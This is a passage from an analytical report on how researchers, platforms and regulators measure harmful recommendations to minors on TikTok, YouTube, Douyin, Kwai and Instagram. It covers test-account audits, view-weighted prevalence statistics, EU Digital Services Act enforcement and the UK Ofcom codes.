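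The levels differ mainly because the audits defined and labelled harm differently, so only comparisons within a row are useful, and these are inconsistent. Eltaher and colleagues conclude that 13-year-olds see more harmful videos and see them sooner. On YouTube, their first appeared after about three minutes of scrolling. But in Italy and Sweden, Saffari and Pierri's accounts with a stated age of 13 had much lower rates of harmful videos than those with a stated age of 19. In all the audits, accounts with a stated age of 13 still received harmful videos.

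The YouTube age gap that Eltaher and colleagues emphasise may also be smaller than it looks. The 13-year-old's passive account had a harmful share of 15%, but the searching account for the same age had only 8%, even though it had looked up terms such as "fasting" and "depressed". That difference is about as large as the one between the passive accounts of a minor and an adult. The paper lists only one account for each combination of platform, age and method, so the age gap could easily be chance variation between accounts.

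Xue, Corso and colleagues report minimal differences by age, but their evidence is weak too. GPT-4o labelled the videos from their descriptions alone, and when people checked a sample, they found that only 59% of the videos it had flagged were harmful. They judged 26 of 50 videos from adults' accounts to be harmful and 15 of 50 from minors' accounts. If the videos were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. Half of the sample came from searches by one adult and one minor, so the sample can't settle the question, but it suggests GPT-4o may have missed a real difference.

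Searching more clearly weakened the effect of age. Saffari and Pierri had every account search for 21 terms related to harms such as gambling and restrictive diets. Between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, depending on country and age. For the 13-year-old accounts, videos that TikTok restricts to adults made up 24% to 35% of the results, close to the figures for adult accounts. High rates of harmful results are unsurprising when the search terms name harmful subjects, but working age limits should have kept the restricted videos out of the 13-year-old accounts' results. When the accounts returned to scrolling, the harmful share fell to roughly its earlier level.

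### Advertising to minors on TikTok

In December 2025, Solarova and colleagues used German internet connections to test whether TikTok uses minors' interests to choose the advertisements they see. They counted "formal" advertisements, which companies pay TikTok to show; "disclosed" ones, which are posts that the creator has labelled as commercial; and "undisclosed" ones, which are commercial posts without that label. EU law bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only the formal kind.

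The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because both people and the labelling model had difficulty with its videos. The other three pairs received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. In the fitness pair, the adult account received 301 formal advertisements and the minor account received none. In the gaming pair, the adult account received 208 and the minor account 7. In the beauty pair, the minor account received more than the adult account, 21 compared with 6.

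To measure profiling, the researchers compared each account with accounts of the same age group that had other interests:

profiling effect = (share of this account's advertisements on its own topic) − (share on that topic for the other accounts)

For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 disclosed and undisclosed advertisements (91.9%) were about beauty. For the other minors the share was 5.6%, a difference of 86.3 percentage points. The same comparison for each of the three minors gave differences of 84 to 93 points.

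Solarova and colleagues describe this as five to eight times the effect of formal advertising on adults, but that compares different kinds of advertisement. For disclosed and undisclosed advertisements, the effects for adults were 60 to 87 points, so minors' interests shaped these advertisements only somewhat more strongly than adults' interests did.

The script also explains much of the pattern, because the accounts liked and saved videos on their topic. Undisclosed advertisements are ordinary posts in the feed, so a recommender that showed more beauty videos would also show more beauty advertisements. To show that TikTok targeted the advertisements in particular, the auditor would have to compare them with the non-commercial videos in the same feed. The legal argument doesn't depend on that comparison, because minors received commercial posts chosen to fit their interests whether or not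 TikTok treated those posts as advertising.

### Imitating teenagers on Douyin and Kwai

Zhou and colleagues based their accounts on a survey of 683 Chinese students aged 12 to 17. Depending on age, 55% to 70% of the students liked videos and 38% to 51% followed other accounts. The researchers' system, PHTV-Scout (named after "potentially harmful teen videos"), used two types of account. Three "cold-start" accounts had no history. Nine others first liked 10 to 20 common videos, such as videos about school life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators, such as people who give study tips.

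After that, all the accounts only watched videos. This was less realistic, but the researchers did not want to promote harmful videos by liking or sharing them. They planned to list the users' ages as 13, 15 and 17, but the platforms required identity checks for users under 14, so they listed the youngest as 14.

The full collection contains 186,727 videos. The researchers' classifier flagged 6.11% of the videos in the recommendation feeds as potentially harmful, about twice the corrected prevalence. More than half of the flagged videos sexualised minors. Another 17% showed dangerous stunts, and 10% showed unhealthy habits such as smoking.

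Zhou and colleagues then looked for what drove exposure and found the largest change after a government crackdown on harmful content for teenagers in September 2025. For one cold-start account, the flagged share fell from 14.6% in July to 2.9% in October, and for an account with a history it fell from 12.9% to 3.1%. Both were still below 4% in December. The October shares are below the classifier's false-alarm rate when tested, so nearly all of those flags could be mistaken, and the true drop may have been larger than the reported drop of at least 75%.

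The crackdown is the most plausible cause of the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Much of July falls in the school holidays, when teenagers watch far more, according to the survey, though the low December figures make a purely seasonal explanation less likely. The platforms may also have changed their algorithms for other reasons.

The platform mattered less, with identical accounts having a flagged share of 3.7% on Kwai and 2.7% on Douyin. Gender and urban or rural location changed the share by less than one percentage point, and age had no consistent effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a user's fixed traits have negligible influence, but they used no adult accounts, so their evidence covers only differences among teenagers.

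The most striking result came from one account that opened the comments on more than 50 harmful videos on 6 December, without liking or writing anything. Its flagged share had averaged 4% in October. It was 32% on the day of the test, 51% the day after and still above 41% on 10 December, before falling to 12 or 13%. False alarms can't easily explain changes this large. But the test used a single account, and there was no comparison account that opened the comments on 50 harmless videos to show whether the subject of the videos made the difference. The platform may also have treated opening the comments as a strong sign of interest, so the result doesn't show that a brief glance at one harmful video would transform a feed.

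### A standard set by Kyrgyz families

The audits described so far used categories from platform rules, laws or researchers. Escher and colleagues started with parents' worries. They studied 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, for eight months, and caregivers said that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. These parents saw a feed full of Russian cartoons as a threat to their children's connection to their language and family traditions, although no ratings board would restrict a cartoon for being in Russian.

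The researchers did not tell YouTube an age, because earlier audits had found no significant effect of age settings on its recommendations. Instead, each program watched ten videos to establish the persona of a child or an adult interested in Kyrgyz or Russian videos. It then browsed for eight steps, recording the top six recommendations at each. The researchers ran each persona 41 to 47 times. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos from the audit's experiments. Two people judged each video, and a third settled disagreements.

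The programs continued to receive Kyrgyz recommendations after watching Kyrgyz videos for adults, but not after watching Kyrgyz children's videos. Programs that had watched the children's videos, as a child with a strong interest in Kyrgyz cartoons would, were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new user with no history.

Search results had a similar bias. Escher and colleagues took popular search terms from Google, translated them so that Kyrgyz and Russian were equally represented, and compared the results for children's subjects with those for adults' subjects. The odds that a result was in Russian were 1.5 times as high for children's subjects, and the odds that it was in Kyrgyz were about an eighth as high. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", mostly brought up Russian videos.

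The language spoken locally made little difference to new users' home pages. The researchers opened YouTube 232 times in Bishkek, the capital, and 232 times in Kochkor, a village in a region where almost nobody speaks Russian as a first language. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek. Russian ones were slightly more common in Kochkor, but that difference could be due to chance.

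The audit supports the parents' description of what YouTube recommends, but it can't show how much of the problem is due to ranking, because there may be fewer Kyrgyz videos for children, despite efforts by UNICEF and others to publish them. The audit also didn't test whether the recommendations changed the way children speak. The share of Russian recommendations fell when a program imitated a parent and child sharing a device, so families could try sharing one.

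The method doesn't automatically work in other places. When Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected French, the former colonial language, to dominate, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers didn't know what local families were worried about, so they couldn't say whether these recommendations were good or bad.

### Are scripted accounts enough like children?

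An average from test accounts is a poor estimate of what the average child sees. Test accounts lack a real child's friends, several interests and changing moods. Most of them also use a web browser on a computer, whereas children mainly use phones. A platform may also recognise an account as automated and treat it differently.

Saffari and Pierri suggest reading their rates as upper bounds on what TikTok can serve under simple rules of engagement. That seems too confident, since a child who lingers on harmful videos could easily be shown more of them than an account that skips everything within a second.

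Test accounts are better suited to showing what a platform does under specified conditions. If an account with a stated age of 13 receives a video that the platform's rules forbid for minors, the safeguard has failed in that case, even if the account isn't typical. Reports from real children can show whether such exposure is common outside the experiment. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, more than two-thirds of each age group said they had come across at least one type of harmful video. The survey relied on memory and didn't measure how often this happened, but its results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to scripted accounts.

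### Does the script produce the result?

Eltaher and colleagues describe an Amnesty International investigation that used 40 accounts posing as 13-year-olds. For the accounts that showed an interest in mental health, nearly half of the videos were potentially harmful within five to six hours. A platform could reply that its algorithm only responded to the script, since a program that watches every dieting video to the end and skips everything else can be expected to get a feed full of dieting videos.

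*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this objection and two ways to meet it. An auditor can run a pair of programs, one of which copies a real user's choices while the other follows recommendations at random. Comparing the two separates the user's preferences from the algorithm's contribution. Alternatively, the auditor can compare a real person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, as Efstratiou and colleagues did with data from 806 American Twitter users. The second method would be hard to use with children, because researchers would have to collect their feeds.

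For a concern such as dieting, an auditor could run three groups of accounts: one that lingers on dieting videos, one that lingers just as long on football videos, and one that treats all videos alike. If dieting videos filled the first group's feeds faster than football videos filled the second's, personalisation alone would not explain the difference. The third group would show how much dieting material the platform recommends to accounts that have shown no preference for it.

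The objection is also weaker for children than for adults. A 14-year-old who pauses at a frightening video has not made a considered request for more, and parents may reasonably want to know how quickly a feed responds to a pause like that. An audit can measure that, as long as the auditor presents the result as a response to lingering and not as the normal feed.

### Small samples

When calculating an audit's margin of error, it is more appropriate to treat the accounts as the sample than the videos, because each video influences what follows in the same feed. Xue, Corso and colleagues collected about 3,520 videos from ten minors' accounts. In the median account 2.3% were harmful, but two accounts had rates of about 14% and 25%. If the other eight were all at the median, the average would be 5.7%. Treating the videos as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points,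 while treating the ten accounts as the sample would give about 5.5 points.

Saffari and Pierri checked for this problem by recalculating the uncertainty for one phase of their audit, drawing accounts at random and then videos from those accounts. The margins barely changed in most cases, which is reassuring, but three accounts per country and age are too few to estimate how often an unusual feed occurs.

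Small counts can also make a chance difference look like a finding. In the advertising audit, three of the seven formal advertisements shown to the minor interested in gaming matched that interest, compared with two of 21 for the other minors. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but its test is unreliable for such small numbers. Under an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion.

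### Repeating an audit on a changing platform

Audit results can go out of date quickly, because a platform can change its algorithm at any time, and the videos and the news change even if it doesn't. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, about 24% of the videos shown to test accounts posing as 13-year-olds in France and Sweden were harmful in early January 2026. In April, before any searching, the shares for the 13- and 16-year-old accounts in those countries were between 9% and 19%. Each group had only about 100 labelled videos, so some of the drop may be chance, but a regulator who saw only the January results would get a different impression from one who saw only April's.

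When a repeated audit gives a new result, the cause could be the platform, the script or the labelling. Auditors who have kept the original material can narrow this down by relabelling the old videos to see whether the labelling standard has shifted, and by rerunning the old script to see whether the feed has changed. Saffari and Pierri plan to release their code, search terms, instructions to the model and video identifiers for this purpose. Other researchers will still be unable to view videos that are no longer online.

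An audit's results are best treated as describing a platform at the time of data collection. The Douyin and Kwai results are useful partly because the researchers repeated the same measurement in July, October and December. The July measurement alone would have given a prevalence several times too high for the rest of the year.

### Protecting children and coders

Test accounts let researchers look for harmful recommendations without showing them to a child. Escher and colleagues chose the method partly to avoid large-scale surveillance of children's viewing. Zhou and colleagues involved children only in their survey. They used mild wording such as "content that made you feel uncomfortable", tried the questions on 50 students first, and obtained consent from the students and their guardians.

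Test accounts can affect other people. An automated like may help a harmful video reach real children, and automated views may reward its creator. Zhou and colleagues avoided likes during collection, while Solarova and colleagues used them to imitate a committed fan and kept the number of accounts small. Using likes is easier to defend for beauty tips than for videos about self-harm.

Automated accounts may also breach a platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that the EU's Digital Services Act permits this for research into systemic risks, and they involved legal and ethics experts in the project. Auditors outside the EU can't rely on that law.

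The main human risk is to the people who watch the videos. Xue, Corso and colleagues had three people label videos that might show violence or self-harm, but said the work needed no ethics board approval because it involved no human subjects. The graduate students who labelled videos for Saffari and Pierri were unpaid. They had been warned about the content and had consented, but they were colleagues of the researchers, which can make it harder to refuse.

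Zhou and colleagues had better safeguards. They limited sessions to two hours with compulsory breaks, let coders stop at any time without penalty, discussed difficult cases afterwards and offered counselling. Coders who suspected that a video was illegal immediately stopped labelling, restricted access to it and reported it through the platform's official channel. Researchers need to settle this procedure with legal advice before they start collecting videos, because in many countries even storing such material is a crime.

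Publication carries risks as well. Zhou and colleagues removed even blurred screenshots from their paper because a reverse image search might identify the young people in them. Instead, they described the videos in general terms. They also gave only an outline of how creators avoid moderation, so that the paper would be of little use to anyone who wanted to do the same.

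## What platforms measure about their own feeds and what regulators require

A platform's staff can measure directly what outside auditors have to estimate with test accounts. The platform's logs record what each user was shown, so staff can draw a random sample of real views, compare age groups and find the users who receive the most harmful material.

Platforms can also experiment on live users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to that review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. A control group can give stronger evidence about a safeguard than an outside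 audit, but it leaves some users without protection that the company thinks they may need.

### View-weighted prevalence

The figure that platforms most often publish is view-weighted prevalence, the share of all views that went to items breaking the platform's rules:

prevalence = Σ vᵢxᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the number of views of item i, and xᵢ is 1 if the item breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose a service has 1,000 videos with a million views in total, and 20 of the videos break its rules. If moderators remove each of the 20 after 50 views, 2% of the videos break the rules but prevalence is only 0.1%. If one of the 20 instead gets 40,000 views before they remove it, prevalence is about 4.1%.

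Nobody can review every view on a large platform, so companies use samples. YouTube calls its measure the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, staff sample views, send the videos to reviewers and calculate the share that break the rules. In a random sample of views, a video with a million views is a thousand times as likely to be picked as one with a thousand. If m of the n sampled views went to rule-breaking videos, the estimate and its margin of error are:

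p = m / n

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 17 of 10,000 sampled views are of rule-breaking content, the estimated share is 0.17%, give or take 0.08 percentage points. Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 points would take about 650,000 reviews. A company can reduce the number of reviews needed by sampling suspicious views more heavily and giving each of them less weight in the estimate.

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* say that the published margins of error don't account for reviewers' mistakes. Wrongly marking one harmless view in every thousand as harmful would add 0.1 percentage points to the measured share of harmful views.

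Companies also use prevalence to decide how a recommender should change. Stray and colleagues describe teams that track the prevalence of an unwanted category as a headline metric and favour changes that lower it. Anything the metric leaves out is less likely to influence those decisions.

### The published rates

| Platform and category | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all rule-breaking videos except spam | Published in April 2021 | 0.16–0.18% |
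| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |

The YouTube figure is the first the company released, and YouTube (2021) described it as more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The others come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The figures don't show which company has the safer feed, because YouTube combines nearly all its rules in one rate, Meta reports each policy area separately, and the two companies' rules differ.

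A platform's violative view rate can change even if people watch the same videos. YouTube's rate rose slightly when it tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some videos that had complied with the old policy now counted as violations. A company could also lower its rate by relaxing a rule.

Meta's figures show that a trend can be hard to interpret. Violent and graphic content made up 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 and 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The share reached 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026, about three times the late-2024 share.

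Meta attributed the first increase to more sharing of such content and to its own efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributed another increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples. It attributed the 2026 increase to real-world events. Some of the tripling is therefore probably real, but the published figures don't show how much.

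Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, another change in method that is likely to complicate the comparison. It could show the effect of the change by labelling one quarter's sample with both the old and new methods and publishing both results.

Outside auditors have checked some of these numbers. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the auditors' opinion that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to specified criteria. This is evidence that Meta followed its own method, but the auditors did not assess whether the method covered everything that might harm a 14-year-old.

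### Heavy exposure behind a low rate

A published rate, like an average across recommendation lists, can hide heavily exposed users. If everyone watches 1,000 videos a month, a rate of 0.2% could mean that each person sees two rule-breaking videos, or that 1% of people see 200 each and the rest see none.

A random sample of single views can't distinguish these cases, because it rarely includes more than a few views from the same person. The platform would need to sample people first and then label many views from each person. With 10,000 people and 50 views each, reviewers would have to label 500,000 views, fewer than the 650,000 in the earlier calculation. If 1% of users were heavily exposed, the sample would include about 100 of them.

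Pooling all ages can also hide greater exposure among minors. If minors accounted for a tenth of YouTube's views and 0.6% of their views were of videos that broke the rules, compared with 0.12% for adults, the overall rate would be about 0.17%. That is within the range YouTube published in 2021, even though the rate for minors would be five times the rate for adults.

### Lawful items that the rates omit

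Rates based on platform rules miss most of the items that are unsuitable only for some viewers. YouTube's reviewers can put an age restriction on a video that doesn't break the rules but may not suit everyone. If a 14-year-old who registered as an adult watches it, the violative view rate does not count that view. The rate also does not count the teenager's view of a diet video that complies with the rules and has no age restriction, however many similar videos the teenager has seen.

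An internal Meta study shows how much a rate that counts only rule-breaking posts can leave out. Reuters' report on the study, *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), describes posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. Duan (段), summarising the report in Chinese, notes that such posts did not break Instagram's rules.

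Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. For the 223 who said they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts were of this kind, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. If the 3.3% covers all 926 of the others, the average for the whole group was about 4.7%, which would have concealed the difference.

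The 223 teenagers also saw nearly twice as much material that Meta classed as mature, risky, or violent and distressing, and it made up 27% of the posts they saw. Meta's researchers stressed that the study did not prove that Instagram made anyone feel worse, since some teenagers may have looked for these posts. But the study shows that a platform can measure lawful, potentially harmful material and report it separately for vulnerable users.

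Meta told Reuters that it was working to align what teenagers see with PG-13 film ratings. Rating each post would help with some of this material but would not limit how many acceptable posts about thin bodies a teenager sees in a row.

### User reports, surveys and donated records

User reports can reveal harms that reviewers would not recognise from the item alone. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the company relies partly on reports because bullying is highly personal and therefore hard for software to detect. A nickname that looks friendly may be an insult that only the recipient and their classmates understand.

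But reports are a poor measure of exposure. As the Kuaishou data showed, people report very little of what they see. Campaigns can also inflate the number of reports about one video, and YouTube excludes suspiciously high volumes from its published counts. Reviewers check reported videos against the platform's rules, so a report about a lawful but upsetting video may lead to no action.

Platforms can use surveys to learn how people felt about what they saw, including lawful material. A platform might ask teenagers whether anything they saw in the past week made them feel worse about their bodies. The answers depend on memory and on how the question is worded, and someone who feels bad may not know which videos contributed.

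A survey result cited by a campaigner can look much worse than the prevalence figure a company publishes, even when both are correct. If 0.2% of videos break the rules and are spread at random through the feed, a teenager who watches 1,000 in a week has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.998^1000).

Donated viewing records give outsiders some of the detail in a platform's logs. European data protection law lets people request a copy of their data, which they can share with researchers. If the copy includes a viewing history, the researchers can label the videos and calculate how often similar ones appeared together. Unlike a test account, this method doesn't require them to guess how a teenager would behave.

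The main weakness is that donors volunteer. Teenagers who are ashamed of what they watch may be the least likely to take part, and those worried about their feeds may be the most likely. A record may also omit videos that have since disappeared, or not show whether a video came from a recommendation or a search. Researchers working with children need suitable consent and a secure way to store the records, which can reveal a child's illness or sexuality.

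The most informative design would combine these sources, as Meta's study did by linking survey answers to the posts each teenager had seen. Outsiders can do the same with donated records, but only a platform can draw a random sample of all its users.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms that minors can use, with an exemption for small companies. It requires platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and it bans the profiling-based advertising discussed in the TikTok audit.

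The European Commission, which enforces the Act together with national regulators, adopted guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. The guidelines advise platforms to give more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to their behaviour, and to reduce the risk that a child keeps being shown harmful material. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when enforcing the article, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the regulators together.

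Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the companies that run these services to assess their "systemic" risks every year, and before launching features likely to affect those risks. The risks include negative effects on minors, public health, and physical and mental well-being, and companies must consider how the design of their recommender contributes to them. Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, with particular attention to side effects on rights such as freedom of expression.

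Companies must also commission independent audits and publish their risk reports and audit reports. Neither article specifies which items to count, how to sample them or what level of exposure is too high.

### What the risk reports contain

Because no measure is required, the reports are mostly descriptive. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that the assessments and audits varied widely and lacked specific metrics and data. The institute has since compared the companies' European reports with internal documents released in American lawsuits.

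*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), the second of these comparisons, concludes that neither Snap nor YouTube provides the data needed to judge whether its measures work. For example, YouTube lists safeguards in its recommender and reminders to take a break, but not how many people use the reminders or what happens when they do. Internal communications suggest that YouTube had not evaluated whether screen-time reminders help people manage their use.

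Snap's European report does not state how many teenagers or parents use Family Center, its main parental-control tool. In a court filing, the plaintiffs put enrolment below 0.33% of teenage users. This figure needs some caution, because the document behind it is sealed and the filing doesn't give the period it covers. But if it is even roughly right, Family Center could have protected only a very small share of Snap's teenage users.

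TikTok's report for 2025 deals more directly with repeated recommendations. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for material that may harm people through repetition even when each video complies with the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", or spacing out similar videos.

TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola points out that one set of ratings covers a broad category that also includes extended use, dangerous challenges and social comparison. The report gives little information about how often similar videos followed one another or how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

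The evidence for the lower rating also fits the risk poorly. It includes figures for videos removed for breaking the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola argues, removal figures can't show whether someone still receives a fifth video on the same theme.

The independent audits don't necessarily fill this gap. Google (2025) reported that its auditor found it compliant with 94% of the audited obligations but gave each service a negative overall opinion, because one failed obligation is enough for that. Google objects that a failure may concern only how it documented its compliance. The objection is fair, and it also means that parents can't use the overall opinion to judge how safe the recommendations are.

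### The finding against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this repeated exposure potentially harmful, especially to minors and vulnerable adults.

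The Commission believes that TikTok did not adequately examine how its algorithm could lead people into these "rabbit holes". Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly.

The Commission also found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appeared. Officials said refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) adds that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm prioritized viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

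The investigators obtained internal documents and data and examined roughly 20,000 videos, assisted by specialists in psychology, psychiatry and system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. A violation rate omits the harm that comes from seeing many such videos. One official said the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

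Officials are keeping the testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That is a reasonable precaution during an investigation, but it means outsiders can't check how the team chose the videos, how many accounts they came from or how it decided that exposure was excessive.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

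The findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the procedure has no fixed deadlines, that earlier fines were well below the maximum, and that the Commission says it would rather solve the problem than impose a penalty.

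The Commission had issued two other preliminary findings against TikTok that year. The February finding concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender. DW reported that TikTok called it "categorically false". The July finding, described in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, dealt with minors mainly as creators. The Commission objected to default settings on minors' public accounts and wanted TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the feed.

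In September, the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act. Martin reports that it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation inspired this provision.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators and researchers check a platform's account of its feed. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how the recommender works. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data if their study concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Applicants must show, among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

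Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025 and give individual users' exposure histories as an example of data that researchers might request. With such data, a university team could measure how many 14-year-olds received long runs of diet videos, without setting up accounts that pose as teenagers or recruiting volunteers. A platform can ask for changes to a request if it lacks the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

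Article 40 also requires large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to provide adequate access. Public data can show how many views a harmful video had, but not whether any of the viewers were children, so the non-public data are more important for auditing children's feeds.

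### The British codes

Britain's Online Safety Act is more specific about what children see. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to each age group of children separately, taking into account how algorithms spread content. The regulator, Ofcom, issued codes of practice in April 2025, and the duties they cover took effect that July.

The codes recommend different treatment for different kinds of content on services where the risk is medium or high:

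- Recommenders should keep pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds.
- They should give much less prominence to other harmful content, such as violence, bullying and dangerous stunts, and to posts that shame body types or promote despair.
- Large services should let children give negative feedback on recommendations, and should act on it.

The codes also recommend highly effective age checks in some circumstances, so that these protections can reach children who registered as adults. Both the British codes and the EU guidelines cover material that is legal for adults. The British codes focus more on the category of each item, while the Commission's case against TikTok is about the sequence of items. An ordinary "what I eat in a day" video may fall into none of the British categories, so a feed of such videos could be harder to challenge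 under the codes' rules on recommenders.

A provider that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duty. It can choose other measures if it records how they meet the law's requirements. This gives companies more certainty than Article 35, but a company could cite an installed filter as evidence of compliance even when an outside test finds that the filter misses many items.

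### Inspection and self-description

British providers can hardly follow the codes without examining content, since a recommender can't exclude self-harm videos that haven't been identified. But the codes don't set a maximum share of harmful recommendations or require providers to publish an estimate of how many get past the filter. In Britain, the largest services must summarise their risk assessments for users, while the EU requires companies to publish the full reports but lets them withhold confidential parts.

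In the EU, the word "effective" in Article 35 is the strongest basis for requiring inspection. A platform can't show that dispersion is effective without checking which videos people received and in what order. Companies have published reports without such evidence, and the Commission has had to investigate to obtain it. Officials said they spent two and a half years developing the tools they used on TikTok, and few national regulators or universities could do the same.

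A common reporting format would make companies' claims easier to check. For example, a platform could publish the share of views on 13- to 17-year-olds' accounts that went to weight-loss videos, and the percentage of those accounts where the share exceeded 30% in a week. It would also have to publish how it defines a weight-loss video and how often its labels are wrong. Companies might respond by keeping feeds just below 30%, so regulators would still need to inspect samples the companies had not chosen.

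## Testing whether filters, reranking and user controls work

A company can respond to poor audit results by filtering items, reordering them or giving users more control. To test whether the change works, an auditor measures what the same users or accounts receive before and after it, using the same standard and labelling method.

### Comparing before and after

Suppose a new filter removes ten of the 11 R-rated films from the 14-year-old's list of 25, along with two suitable films by mistake. Suppose also that the teenager's hidden history contains five suitable films, four of which were on the original list.

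| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Films on the list | 25 | 13 |
| R-rated films | 11 | 1 |
| Unsuitable share | 44% | 8% |
| Suitable films | 14 | 12 |
| Suitable hidden films found | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The filter wrongly removed 2 of the 14 suitable films, or 14%. Auditors sometimes instead report the share of removals that were mistakes, which is 2 of 12 here. Both figures are worth publishing, but the second depends heavily on how common unsuitable items are. If a filter removed everything flagged by the classifier in the earlier example, nearly three-quarters of its removals would be mistakes, but users would lose only 5% of the harmless videos.

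Outsiders can't see what a platform's filter has removed, but they can run matched accounts with the filter on and off and look for suitable items that appear only when it is off.

A before-and-after comparison also needs accounts that never get the remedy, because feeds change for other reasons. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier test-account studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. The estimate should subtract the change that would have happened anyway:

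effect = (after − before, with the remedy) − (after − before, without it)

If the share of unsuitable items falls from 12% to 6% on accounts with a new filter and from 12% to 9% on accounts without it, the filter accounts for 3 percentage points of the 6-point fall.

Most remedies can be made more or less strict, so an auditor can learn little about the trade-off between safety and accuracy from one pair of results. The auditor should test several settings and compare remedies at the same level of exposure. If two filters both reduce the unsuitable share to 8%, the one with the higher nDCG is better. If one filter gives 5% and an nDCG of 0.55 while another gives 8% and 0.60, the first is better only if λ, the weight given to unsuitable items, is above about 1.7.

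### Wrong ages and wrong labels

A filter that hides R-rated films from under-17s needs the user's correct age and the film's correct rating. Suppose 1,000 14-year-olds would each see 10 unsuitable items a week without a filter. The filter hides 80% of these items from users it knows are under 17, but it doesn't protect the 300 teenagers who registered as adults.

| | Unsuitable items seen per week | Reduction |
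|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | |
| Filter as described | 4,400 | 56% |
| Filter that catches 95% | 3,350 | 67% |
| Filter that catches 80%, with half the wrong ages corrected | 3,200 | 68% |

An auditor who used only test accounts with a stated age of 14 would find an 80% reduction but miss the larger problem of children registered as adults. Even perfect labels would leave 3,000 exposures. The auditor should therefore also run accounts that behave like a 14-year-old's but have an adult's date of birth.

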